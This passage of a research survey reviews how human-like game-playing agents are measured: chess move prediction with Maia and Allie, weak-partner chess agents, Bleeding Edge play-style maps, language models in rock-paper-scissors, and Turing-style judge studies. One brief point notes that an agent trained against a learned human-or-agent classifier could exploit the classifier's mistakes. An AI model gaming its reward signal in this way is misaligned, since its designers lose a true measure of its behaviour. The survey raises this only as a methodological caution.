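Allie's result shows that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's finding about search doesn't hold for every model. Allie's search tried an average of 50 continuations per move, and more in positions where it predicted that a person would think for longer. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the benefit was among players rated 2300 or more. A version that always tried 50 continuations also reached 55.9%, so overall accuracy did not depend on adjusting the amount of search to human thinking time. Jacob and colleagues, who penalised departures from human play in Diplomacy, had already used search to improve predictions slightly in chess.

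Search hurt Maia but not Allie. The players' level probably matters, because Maia's test covered ratings only up to 1900. But the networks and search settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) provides better evidence about the effect of player level. Matilda takes the 16 moves that a smaller version of Maia-3 considers most likely, has Stockfish evaluate them, and adjusts their probabilities. For blitz players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. Below 2800 there was hardly any gain, but this is weak evidence about search because Carlson had no Stockfish evaluations for blitz games at those levels.

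A comparison among the strongest players avoids this problem. Carlson trained two versions on the same games, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced prediction error by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, and by 9.6% for those above 3000. (The error is larger when a model gave a low probability to the move that the person played.)

In Go, search barely improved predictions of strong amateurs' moves but reduced the error for professionals by about 2%. The reduction held even for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so the professionals can't simply have been repeating moves they had learned from superhuman programs. Search seems to help predict the moves of people who calculate well themselves.

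### Why accuracy can't reach 100%

People faced with the same position often choose different moves. If 60% of them move a knight and 40% move a bishop, a model that names one move can be right at most 60% of the time. More generally, if *q*(*a* | *s*) is the share of people who play move *a* in situation *s*, the highest possible accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_a q(a \mid s)\Big]$$

This limit depends on the information the model is given. Suppose half of the players in the example have plenty of time, and 90% of them move the knight, while the other half are in a hurry, and only 30% of them do. A model given the time on the clock can be right 90% of the time for the first half and 70% for the second, or 80% overall.

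*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) measured how much such information helps. A model given only the board and the players' ratings matched 47.6% of moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding the clock raised it to 55.2%. These figures come from slower games and include the opening moves, so they aren't comparable with Maia-3's 57.1%.

Nobody knows exactly how close Maia-3 is to the limit of predicting human moves, because most positions after the opening occur only once. Some of its 57.1% accuracy also comes from moves that almost anyone would play, such as recapturing a piece. Stockfish matched up to 41% of human moves in the 2020 tests without having learned anything about people.

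### Human moves and human games

Like the Overcooked models that imitated people, a chess model can predict single moves well and still play a whole game very differently from a person. Zhang and colleagues tested the model Allie in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They set it to imitate a player of its opponent's rating, so it should have won about half the points. Without search, it won about half against weaker players but only 11.1% against those rated above 2400.

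Against opponents rated around 2500, Allie performed at a rating of 2136 without search and 2528 with it. Its move-matching accuracy differed by only 0.2 percentage points between the two versions.

Accuracy depends only on the move to which a model gives the highest probability, but in these games Allie chose moves at random according to their predicted probabilities. If a model gives losing blunders a total probability of 2% in every position, this doesn't lower its accuracy. Over 40 moves, though, the chance of at least one such blunder is 55%, which is far too high for a grandmaster.

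A program that always plays the most likely move has the opposite problem of making too few mistakes, because in most positions the most common move isn't a blunder, even among weak players. Kumar S finds that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders for this reason.

People who played Allie liked its human style but often complained about blunders late in the game, even though its move-matching accuracy was highest then. A few bad mistakes can ruin a game, and the player's impression of it, while barely affecting an average over all moves. The players also knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced what they noticed.

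A model of the average player also needn't resemble any particular player. Suppose half the players rated 1500 prefer to attack and half prefer to defend. A model of the whole group might attack on one move and retreat on the next, which neither kind of player would do. Giving the model the earlier moves helps, because they show which kind of player it is imitating.

Researchers can also train a model on one person's games. Carlson summarises earlier work in which this raised Maia's accuracy by 4 to 5 points for people with at least 5,000 recorded games. With about 1,000 games, the personal version was often worse than the general one. In Carlson's own tests, information about the individual reduced prediction error by 1.39% for players rated 1000 to 1250, but only 0.28% for those rated 2250 to 2500. Weaker players seem to differ more from one another in ways their ratings don't capture.

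### Chess with a weak partner

In ordinary chess, a person can only play against an engine. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied two team versions of the game, in which each side has one strong player and one weak one.

In the tag-team version, a coin toss before every move decides which partner makes it, and the two can't consult each other. The weak partner may have to move next, so the strong player must avoid positions that only a strong player could handle. In the other version, called hand and brain, the strong player (the brain) names a type of piece and the weak player (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain, he often passes over the best move for one that suits a weaker hand.

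The weak partners in these experiments were engines, not people. Most were the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, who rank in roughly the bottom fifth on Lichess. The strong player was usually a small version of Leela with an estimated rating of about 3050. The researchers built three kinds of agent to replace Leela on one of the teams.

The first, Tree, adds search to Maia's network and concentrates the search on moves an 1100-rated player would likely make. It uses no superhuman engine.

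The second, Expector, has a model of its partner and uses Leela to estimate the chance of winning. In the tag-team version, it considers all four possibilities for who makes the next two moves, strong or weak player on each side, and picks the move with the best average result. In hand and brain, it chooses the piece type *p* that maximises

$$\sum_m \Pr(m \mid p)\,w(m)$$

Here Pr(*m* | *p*) is the probability that the hand plays move *m* after hearing *p*, and *w*(*m*) is the chance of winning after that move. Suppose the best knight move gives an 80% chance of winning, but the hand finds it only 30% of the time and otherwise plays a knight move that gives 40%. Naming the knight then gives a 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52% chance of winning. If every bishop move gives 60%, Expector names the bishop, while a brain that looks only for the best move names the knight.

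The third agent, Attuned, starts as Leela and continues training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia. It learns how games go when a weak player makes some of the moves.

### Weaker engines that win as partners

Each new agent partnered with Maia and played between 1,000 and 10,000 games against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives its share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win. The last column shows how the agent did against Leela at ordinary chess, without partners.

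| Strong player on the team | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% or 4.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

Attuned has two figures for ordinary chess because the researchers trained a separate version for each team game. The hand-and-brain version of Expector names only piece types, so it can't play ordinary chess. The paper also gives slightly different hand-and-brain results for Expector (55.0%) and Attuned (56.0%), but both still beat Leela's team.

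Tree lost almost every ordinary game to Leela but beat it in both team games. In the last row, Maia took the strong player's place and its team lost heavily, which shows that being weaker than Leela, or more like the weak partner, isn't enough to win the team games.

To explain the scores, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered a team's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, Expector's moves lowered it by an average of 1.37 percentage points, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But the moves of Expector's weak partner lowered it by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner. Expector lost 0.21 points per move by playing less accurately than Leela and gained 0.84 from the difference between the weak partners.

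That difference could arise because the strong player leaves its partner positions that are easy to play, or because it sets traps for the weak player on the other team. The researchers tested each possibility with an altered version of Expector. The version that only set traps scored 62.5%, and the one that only helped its partner scored 57.0%. Helping alone was therefore enough to beat Leela's team, but setting traps contributed more.

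The hand-and-brain results need the same caution, because a high team score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent brought out the best in its partner. Tree had the highest score, yet its hand played slightly worse moves than Maia would have chosen without a brain. Much of Tree's advantage seems to have come from the other team's mistakes. When Tree made its hand switch to the move Tree had selected, the opponents lost an average of 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 after Leela did the same.

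### Partners the agents weren't built for

The agents' success also depended on who the weak player was. Hamade and colleagues tested agents built for the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, but gave both teams the 1900 version. At tag team, Expector and Attuned still won narrowly, with 53.0% and 51.5%, but Tree fell to 41.5%. At hand and brain, Tree still won, but Expector fell to 45.5% and Attuned to 37.5%. The researchers suspect that these agents had learned to take risks on traps that a better player doesn't fall for. Agents built for the 1900 version beat Leela's team with either version of Maia, except that Tree scored only 50.0% at tag team with the 1900 version.

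Expector and Attuned each scored only 44% when Maia was replaced with a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength, so two weak partners of equal skill were not interchangeable. Expector did better with models of 23 individual people rated between 1400 and 1900, reaching a median score of 53.3%. For each person, it used the general Maia closest to their rating. This suggests that a rough model of human play can be good enough for partners whose exact habits are unknown, but these partners were models, not people.

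### Strength, human-likeness and partnership

These results show that strength at ordinary chess, similarity to human play, and skill at partnering a weak player are separate properties, which are easy to confuse when an agent is judged by a single score. Leela is by far the strongest at ordinary chess, and Maia is the most human-like, but neither is the best partner for a weak player. A good partner also doesn't have to play like a person. Attuned still chose moves similar to Leela's, but did better than Leela when partnered with Maia.

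An agent's playing strength can also trade off against its skill as a partner. Hamade and colleagues made a version of Attuned that learned only from Leela's moves in the team games, not Maia's. It scored 36.5% against Leela at ordinary chess, far more than the usual version, but only 52% at tag team.

Human-like play doesn't guarantee that people will like a partner. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* describes an experiment in which 21 people from a chess club, rated from 400 to 2200, played hand and brain with Maia, which was set to imitate a player rated 1500. The participants could choose either role on each turn. They won 13 of their 21 games, but their average satisfaction with Maia was 2.72 out of 6, and their average trust was 3.

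One participant described Maia's moves as "either reasonable or really, really stupid", and another became convinced it was playing worse on purpose. Several chose to be the brain to limit the damage Maia could do. Participants knew their teammate was an AI but not how strong it was, and some had expected it to be better than they were. Mistakes that would seem normal from a club player may have been harder to accept from a computer. The experiment had no other AI teammate, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred a stronger engine or one that adapted its moves to them.

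## Comparing styles of play with records of human players

Move-matching accuracy scores each position separately. After each prediction, the test returns the model to the human player's game, so the model never continues from its own choices. *Mini-Psych-Agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can hide. Two language models followed fixed, human-like sequences of choices in four psychological tasks and were asked at each step what they would have done. They would have chosen differently 43% to 53% of the time, so they were mostly continuing games that they would rarely have reached by themselves.

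Single moves also show little about how much players differ. An agent can match a group's average without playing like anyone in it, as with the chess model that mixes attackers and defenders. Researchers have to compare whole games by many people to notice this.

Lin distinguishes three ways to compare an agent's style of play with records of human players: hand-written features of play, models that learn styles from data, and direct comparisons of how often players choose each action, either overall or in similar situations. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) is a large study that uses hand-written features.

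### Tasks that a player can take up or leave

Sharma and colleagues had records of about 100,000 games of Bleeding Edge, an online video game for two teams of four. In the mode they studied, teams collect power cells and carry them to platforms to score. Players choose among 13 characters, some better at causing damage, others at healing allies or surviving attacks.

The researchers describe play as a series of tasks, which they call task-sets. Each has an affordance condition, which determines when the player could do the task, and a completion condition, which determines whether the player did it. One task is running from a healthy enemy:

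- **Affordance.** The nearest enemy is within 2,100 distance units and has more than half of its health left.
- **Completion.** The player is moving away from that enemy, which is still within 3,500 units.

The matching "fight" task is complete when the player damages the enemy. For each such pair, the researchers found every timestep at which both tasks were available and calculated how often the player completed each one *x* timesteps later:

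$$P(x) = \frac{\text{completions } x \text{ timesteps after both tasks were available}}{\text{timesteps at which both tasks were available}}$$

This gives one curve for fighting and one for fleeing. Each curve provides three numbers: the area under it, the height of its peak and the time of the peak. These six numbers and the three fight-to-flight ratios make nine for each pair of tasks, or 36 per player across the four pairs. A program called UMAP then drew a flat map on which players with similar numbers lie close together.

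The human map covers 637 games played as Daemon, one of the damage characters, by 123 people who had each played at least three. The researchers made a second map from tasks about exploring or exploiting, such as heading straight for the nearest power cells or moving away from them. They compared both maps with 116 one-minute runs of an artificial agent playing Daemon.

The maps did not group people or the agent's runs by score, and players with similar habits had both high and low scores. People were spread out by how readily they fought, while almost all the agent's runs favoured fleeing. People also differed in how much they explored. The agent's runs varied somewhat in this too, but did not separate into explorers and exploiters.

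For playing alone or with allies, the researchers compared percentages:

| Character | People playing alone | Agent playing alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Daemon | 44% | 74% |
| ZeroCool | 31% | 70% |
| Makutu | 35% | 70% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the agent is not aligned with human players.

### Why the agent may have looked so solitary

This agent learned by behaviour cloning from about 7,900 hours of human play, predicting which buttons the player would press from what was on the screen. Because it was never trained to maximise its score, it can't show how such training affects an agent's style. The experiment instead tests whether imitation preserves the variety in human play. There is reason to doubt that it does. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) points out that standard imitation methods assume that all the recordings come from a single expert, and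 so fail to capture the differences between people.

The comparison of variety is also uneven. The 123 points on the human map represent 123 different people, but the agent's 116 points represent runs of one model. Sharma and colleagues assume that each run counts as a different player because the model picks its actions partly at random. But randomness in one player's choices isn't the same as differences between players. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested this assumption with language models in two economic games. In one, each player tries to guess two-thirds of the group's average guess. Human guesses reflected several depths of reasoning, whereas each model's guesses clustered at one or two values, and more random sampling only widened the cluster. Teo's measure of spread was 0.109 for copies of one model with the same settings,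 0.179 for a mixture of models and settings, and 0.200 for people. It would be fairer to compare the agent's 116 runs with 116 games played by one person.

The agent's solitary play may have a simpler explanation, which is that its teammates could not respond to it. Each run began at a random moment from a recorded game, and from then on the other seven players repeated their last action, so someone who had been running forward kept running forward. The paper counts a chance to rejoin teammates when none of them is within 3,500 units, and counts the player as having rejoined them once one comes within 2,100, regardless of who moved. In the human games, a teammate could turn back for a straggler, but in the agent's runs no teammate could choose to turn back or wait. A person in the same situation might also have spent most of the minute alone. Having people play from the same starting moments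 with the same unresponsive players would test this.

Unresponsive enemies may have affected the fighting results too, though the direction of the effect is harder to guess. The agent also fought so rarely that the amount of fighting could not vary much from run to run.

The human map's organisation by fight and flight is unsurprising, since the ratio used to colour it is also one of the 36 numbers used to draw it. The fact that people differ is more informative, but the differences may not be lasting traits. An appendix covers 23 people who had played several games as both Daemon and ZeroCool. Twelve kept the same label, fighter or fleer, and 11 changed it. Sixteen were fleers as Daemon and 13 were fleers as ZeroCool, so chance alone would give about 12 matches. In this small group, how somebody played one character didn't help predict how they would play the other.

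The finding about score is better supported, though Sharma and colleagues judged it by looking at coloured maps and don't report a correlation coefficient. For people at least, it means a player's score reveals little about whether they like to fight or run.

### A different measure in the same game

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, trained a similar imitation agent on 9,875 hours of Bleeding Edge. They looked at a much simpler behaviour, which of three jump pads the agent took to leave the small island where each match starts. In 1,000 runs, the agent reproduced the variety in human choices quite well, using all three pads and preferring the middle one, as people do.

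It also failed to reach any pad in 44% of its runs, which would be unusual for a person starting a match. The agents in the two studies weren't identical, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, an imitation agent in this game could be called uniform or varied, depending on what one counts.

The result also depends on which people the agent is compared with. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) describes an imitation agent for a shooting game. The researchers laid a 60-by-60 grid over the map and recorded how much time the agent spent in each square during 100 minutes of play. They then calculated the earth mover's distance, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one pattern of time into another. The agent's distance from a set of recorded online human games was 0.447, and that of the game's built-in bot was 0.624. A second set of human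 recordings was 0.977 from the first, farther than either the agent or the bot.

### A statistical test for human-like movement

Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, turned the comparison of movements into a statistical test. They cut each recorded path into short pieces and shifted every piece to start from the same point, so that only the movement counted and not the location. To compare a sample of human pieces *x* with a sample of agent pieces *y*, they used the maximum mean discrepancy:

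$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here *k* measures how similar two pieces are, and *x*′ and *y*′ are other pieces from the same sources as *x* and *y*, respectively. *D* is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as pieces from different sources become less similar relative to pieces from the same source.

They calculated *D* for 1,000 pairs of samples, then mixed all the pieces together and calculated *D* for another 1,000 pairs drawn from the mixture. If the agent moves like a person, mixing makes no difference. The result, *p*, is the share of mixed distances that exceed a low cut-off taken from the unmixed ones. At the setting used below, identical movement gives a *p* of about 0.90, and very different movement gives 0.

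In one experiment, two people and two agents collected tokens in 40 random mazes while avoiding enemies. One agent had learned from reward, gaining a point for each token and losing one for falling off or being attacked. The other followed a script that took it to the nearest token.

| Player | Tokens collected | Share of maximum reward | Steps per maze segment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First person | 100% | 96.6% | 190 |
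| Second person | 100% | 92.6% | 222 |
| Agent trained on reward | 96% | 89.5% | 288 |
| Scripted agent | 100% | 85.4% | 163 |

The test distinguished the scripted agent from the people, with a *p* of 0, but the trained agent's figures would be hard to tell from the people's without labels. For pieces 16 steps long, the trained agent got 0.75 when compared with both people, and the two people got 0.79 when compared with each other. For pieces four steps long, the agent's figure was slightly higher, at 0.74 to 0.70.

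An agent that learned only from reward can move in a human-like way, at least by this test, which is a counterexample to the idea that reward always produces alien behaviour. But the evidence comes from two people, and the longest pieces compared were 32 steps, from mazes that took up to about 12,900 steps. The test compares how players move more than how they plan, so an agent could pass it while visiting the rooms in an order that no person would choose.

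Colbert and Saeedi also applied the test to recordings from a commercial game, in which two reward-trained agents reached their targets about as successfully as people. Two random halves of the human recordings scored about 0.90 when compared with each other. One agent scored about 0.20 and the other about 0.08, which matched the human judges' ranking. The scores can be used to rank the agents but not as absolute measures, because they depend on the test's settings. A stricter setting lowered the better agent's score from about 0.20 to below 0.02, even though its movements were exactly the same.

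### Language models in repeated rock-paper-scissors

Movement data aren't much use for studying language models, which usually choose from a list of actions. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models learn about an opponent. It uses existing records of 411 people who had played up to 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 bots, each with a pattern that an observant player could exploit. Four language models from 2025 then played the same bots under nearly the same instructions, 20 games per bot.

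Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mostly because they found the patterns sooner. Against the simpler bots, people who kept playing reached a similar win rate. The open model GPT OSS 120B got worse as the games went on.

To explain the scores, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to produce programs that predict a player's next move, with extra credit for simplicity. The best simple program for human players uses three numbers to track how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The programs for the two Gemini models use a three-by-three table to track which move tends to follow which. The program for GPT 5.1 uses a three-by-three-by-three table, so it can take the opponent's last two moves into account.

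Programs written to describe people's play predicted the language models' play significantly worse than the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true, even after the researchers refitted the programs' parameters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the programs are hypotheses about how the players think. The programs for people also describe an average person. Some of the 411 people may well have noticed which move follows which, but a single program for everyone would tend not to capture how they played.

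In that game, the models' higher scores came with more detailed tracking than people seem to do. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a different contrast in 20 invented text games with hidden and often absurd rules, such as an office where stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average peak score of 80.1, compared with 84.3 for the best human players, but it averaged higher over all attempts, 61.0 to 53.5. The best human players tried more varied strategies and repeated themselves less, while agents often stuck with the first plan that partly worked. Li and colleagues picked these people for their peak scores, so they aren't typical players, but peak scores alone don't show the difference in style.

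### Networks trained on people as graders

An agent that plays freely soon reaches situations that do not appear in the human records. Cao and colleagues therefore train a small neural network for each of 25 psychological tasks, a few of them games, on records from more than 500 people per task. Each network estimates how likely a person would be to take each action after any history. An agent then plays by itself, and its grade is the average log-probability that the network gives to its actions. The researchers rescale this grade so that 0 is random play and 1 is the average for people whose records were not used in training.

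One study tested three language models from 2026 with five kinds of memory. GPT-5.6 Luna, given a full record of the session so far, averaged 1.005, which seems to indicate perfectly humanlike play.

In a task about choosing doors in a castle, one model scored 1.249 but repeated its previous choice of first door 95.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for simulated people. In a task where each pump of a balloon earns a point but may burst it, people tried about 37 pumps per balloon, while the agents' averages ranged from 1.5 to 5.3.

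The grade is flawed because it rewards predictability. Suppose people choose left 70% of the time and right 30%. An agent that chooses in the same proportions averages 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61. An agent that always goes left gets ln 0.7 = −0.36, which is a better score. Cao and colleagues found that repeating the best single action outscored real people in 17 of 20 tasks.

In general, the expected grade is

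$$\mathbb{E}[\bar S] = -H - D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where *H* is the randomness of the agent's choices and *D*_KL is the divergence of its choice probabilities from the network's. An agent can raise its grade by choosing more like people or just by becoming less random. The divergence alone is a better measure. It is 0 for an agent that chooses with human probabilities, and in the left-or-right example it is 0.36 for one that always goes left. The researchers could estimate it only for the two models that revealed their action probabilities. For those, most of the improvement that memory brought to the grade came from more predictable choices.

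Memory usually helped the agents perform better, and across 17 tasks with a correct answer, better performance tended to go with a higher grade for human-likeness, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. The researchers also checked features of whole sessions, such as how often an agent switched or repeated a choice. Without memory, 53% of these features were within the range of simulated people, compared with only 34% with the full record. An agent can therefore score better and get a better grade for its individual choices while its behavior over the whole session becomes less human-like.

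The networks learned from human histories, so their estimates are guesses in the unusual situations that agents create. The comparison is also limited because people did the original tasks with pictures and under time pressure, while the models read text.

### Playing like people and playing with them

None of these comparisons required an agent to cooperate with a person. In Bleeding Edge, an agent could stay near its allies as often as people do but never heal them. Colbert and Saeedi's test removes the location of each movement, so it can't distinguish a player who makes way for a teammate from one who blocks them.

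An agent that plays exactly like a person may still not be a good partner for that person. In the earlier game of left, right or safe, one person went left 90% of the time and right 10%. An agent with the same habits, choosing independently, would match the person's choice 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time and earn an average of 8.2 points. An agent that always went left would average 9. If the person instead chose left and right equally often, an agent that did the same would average 5, less than the 6 it would earn by always playing safe.

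## Human judges asked to tell agents from people

Human judges watch an agent or play against it, then say whether they think it is a person. They can base their judgment on anything they notice, whereas comparisons with recorded play, such as statistical measures of movement, capture only what a researcher decided to measure.

This kind of test goes back to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a judge could converse by text with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. Plaat notes that such a test shows whether people think behaviour is human, not whether it is intelligent. A chess program might need to make deliberate mistakes to pass, because its strength would reveal that it is a machine.

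### Forced choices, ratings and rankings

In a forced choice, the judge sees one person and one agent and has to say which is the person. Judges who can't tell will be right half the time on average, so chance performance is 50%. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) makes this precise. An agent passes if

$$\Pr[\text{judge is right}] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where ε is a small advantage over guessing. An agent that fooled judges 80% of the time would satisfy this inequality, but it wouldn't be indistinguishable from a person. The judges would be noticing a difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it, and anyone who reversed their answers would be right 80% of the time.

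When judges rate each player separately, they may call every player human, or none. Chance performance then has no fixed value, and a bot's rating means little without the same judges' ratings of real people.

In a ranking, judges compare agents with each other. An agent can come first without looking at all human if the others look worse.

### The BotPrize contest

*A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) describes the contest that brought the Turing test to video games. In the 2008 BotPrize final, five judges each played a series of ten-minute matches of the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. In every match, the judge faced one person and one bot. The organisers switched off chat and gave all the players random names. The human opponents played for a cash prize and had no reason to care whether they looked human.

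Judges rated both opponents on a five-point scale, with "human" at the top. To pass, a bot had to convince four of the five judges, and none did. Hingston set the threshold at 80% instead of 50% because judges could call both opponents human, so a real person could in principle convince everyone.

By 2012 the contest had changed so that players tagged opponents as human or bot with a special gun during the match, and the target was for a bot to be judged human 50% of the time. UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012) reports that two bots reached 52%, while the human players averaged 40%. The human average is a better yardstick than the 50% target because an agent that judges couldn't tell from a person would also have scored about 40%. By that measure, the two bots seemed more human than the average human player.

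One of the winners, UT^2, came from the University of Texas at Austin. Its designers used a process modelled on evolution, in which the neural networks that fight best survive. If the only goal is to eliminate opponents, this produces perfect aim, which no person has. The designers therefore made the bot's aim worse during rapid movement and at long range, then optimized the networks within those limits. They also imitated the way people chase an opponent out of a grudge even when it doesn't help them.

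The other winner, MirrorBot, copied the behaviour of the players around it, and the paper *MirrorBot* argues that this made it seem more human. *In Artificial Intelligence Competition, Two Bots Pass for Human* (Taylor, 2012) reports that researchers credited both bots' success to their imperfect play.

Training for performance also helped the agent seem human. Risto Miikkulainen, who led the Texas team, told UT Austin Computer Science that the combat network "evolved to be good also acted much like humans do". The team had considered also rewarding it for resembling recorded human play but found this unnecessary. An agent trained to win with roughly human limits on its aim may find some of the tactics people use.

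### Running to a target

Judges who watch a whole match see so much that it is hard to tell what convinced them. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues therefore tested only navigation in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021). Judges compared short videos of a character running to a target on a large game map.

The researchers trained two agents by rewarding them for reaching the target quickly and without dying. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of the target. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image of the scene. Both learned to reach the target reliably, but judges could usually tell them from people.

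Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, repeated the test with paid online workers and added a third agent. The first two agents had swung the camera wildly, run into walls and sometimes moved oddly slowly, so the third was a version of the hybrid agent that was penalized for each of these behaviors and could turn by smaller angles. All three agents reached the target in about 12 seconds on average, so differences in skill can't explain the results.

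| Agent | Devlin and colleagues: judges | Mean accuracy | Milani and colleagues: judges | Median accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Symbolic | 30 | 77% | 50 | 83% |
| Hybrid | 30 | 84% | 50 | 83% |
| Hybrid with added penalties | – | – | 92 | 50% |

The third agent met Milani and colleagues' criterion for passing, which was that the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy had to include 50%. Like the earlier agents, it learned from reward, without imitating anyone. At least for running across a map, the earlier agents looked artificial because of what their reward left out.

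A weakness of the criterion is that an agent passes when the researchers fail to find a difference. Using fewer judges widens the interval, which makes passing easier. The study's 92 judges are a reasonable number, but they all watched the same six pairs of videos. Adding judges would measure reactions to those videos more precisely, but it wouldn't show how people would react to the agent's other runs.

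Devlin and colleagues also had judges compare the two original agents with each other. One group rated the hybrid agent more human-like 78% of the time, and the other group did so 62% of the time. Yet when each agent was compared with a person, judges correctly identified the hybrid as the agent slightly more often than the symbolic one. The researchers suspect that judgements of human-likeness depend on what else the judge has just seen.

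### Replacing the judges with a program

Collecting human judgements after every round of an agent's training would be far too slow, so Devlin and colleagues trained six kinds of neural network to tell agents from people. The networks learned from recordings labelled as human or agent and were then tested on recordings of other players. The best two were right 85% of the time, using only the character's position on the map.

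All six networks were bad at judging whether one agent looks more human than another, which is the comparison a designer needs most. Their choices between the symbolic and hybrid agents agreed poorly with people's. Devlin and colleagues also advise against using such a network as a training reward, because an agent can learn to exploit the network's mistakes instead of becoming more human-like.

### The reasons judges gave

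Milani and colleagues asked judges to explain each choice and analysed 395 of the explanations. Judges mostly mentioned how smoothly the character moved, whether it responded sensibly to its surroundings, and whether it seemed to know where it was going. They generally associated all three with people.

The less accurate judges were more likely to treat smooth movement as a sign of a machine. They seem to have expected an AI to move perfectly, but the first two agents moved jerkily. Judges gave much the same kinds of reasons whichever agent they saw. A rule like "the smoother player is the human" stops working once a designer makes an agent that moves smoothly.

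Judges' confidence was a poor predictor of their accuracy. They felt about as sure of their choices with the agent that passed as with the symbolic agent, which they usually identified as an agent. Experience with video games didn't make judges more accurate, though Milani and colleagues expect that it would in a full game.

The question also caused some confusion. The researchers had asked which video moved "more like a human would in the real world". One judge objected that a real person would be badly hurt by such a long jump. Another thought a character that bumped into a wall was human, because players get distracted and look away. The first judge was considering how a real person would move, and the second how a person would play the game. An agent could do well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

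### Robot hands restricted to human-like movements

Two newer studies compare agents trained only for success with agents that must build their behaviour from human-like sequences of actions. The agents control a simulated robot hand that opens a door, hammers a nail, turns a pen or moves a ball. Although these tasks are not games, the studies report both task success and human judgements for the same agents, so the two can be compared. The navigation studies didn't allow this comparison because all their agents were about equally successful.

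Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, had 25 recordings per task of people controlling the hand. In principle, their agent solves

$$\max_{(a_t,\dots,a_{t+L-1})\,\in\,\mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+L-1}\gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i\Big]$$

The agent looks for the next *L* actions that earn the most reward, but considers only sequences in 𝓗, the set of human action sequences. Searching all the recordings at every step would be too slow, so the researchers trained a network to condense them into 8 or 16 typical sequences, each eight or nine actions long. The agent picks one, and the network adapts it to the hand's current position.

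*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, finer level of typical sequences. Both groups combined the restriction with three existing learning methods, RLPD, IQL and SAC. Judges watched one video of a human and one of an agent, and had to pick the human. The last two columns show how often they picked the agent.

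| Agent | Task success | Judges fooled, 2025 | Judges fooled, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RLPD | 68% | 24% | 25% |
| RLPD, one level | 52% | 39% | 37% |
| RLPD, two levels | 61% | – | 43% |
| IQL | 14% | 13% | 13% |
| IQL, one level | 39% | 32% | 32% |
| IQL, two levels | 68% | – | 38% |
| SAC | 19% | 19% | 18% |
| SAC, one level | 28% | 34% | 33% |
| SAC, two levels | 32% | – | 34% |
| Behaviour cloning | 11% | 24% | 24% |

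The restriction made agents look more human with all three methods. It raised the success rate with IQL and SAC but lowered it with RLPD, the strongest of the three. Ordinary RLPD and two-level IQL both had a 68% success rate, but judges took two-level IQL for human considerably more often.

The studies had only 19 and 22 judges. If Luqman and colleagues divided their trials equally among the ten agents, each rate in the last column is based on about 53 choices. The best agent's 43% is then compatible with guessing, but the difference between 43% and 37% could easily be chance. The judges also saw clips from each agent's five best runs out of 25, chosen partly for resembling human movement, whereas the success rates don't come from selected runs.

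The judges in Guo and colleagues' study commented on behavior that the success rate did not measure. Ordinary RLPD opened the door 96% of the time, but it pressed the handle with the back of the hand. One judge complained that it "opened the door rudely".

In the hammering task, the success measure penalised human-like behaviour. An agent failed if it hadn't finished within 200 steps, but the people in the recordings took 451 steps on average. Under this limit, ordinary RLPD succeeded every time and the one-level version 56% of the time. When Guo and colleagues raised the limit to 450 steps, the one-level version's success rate rose to 72%.

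Both groups also ranked the agents by having judges compare them in pairs. RLPD with one level won 71% of its comparisons in 2025 and 48% in 2026. The 2026 ranking left out the ordinary agents, which had been easy to beat.

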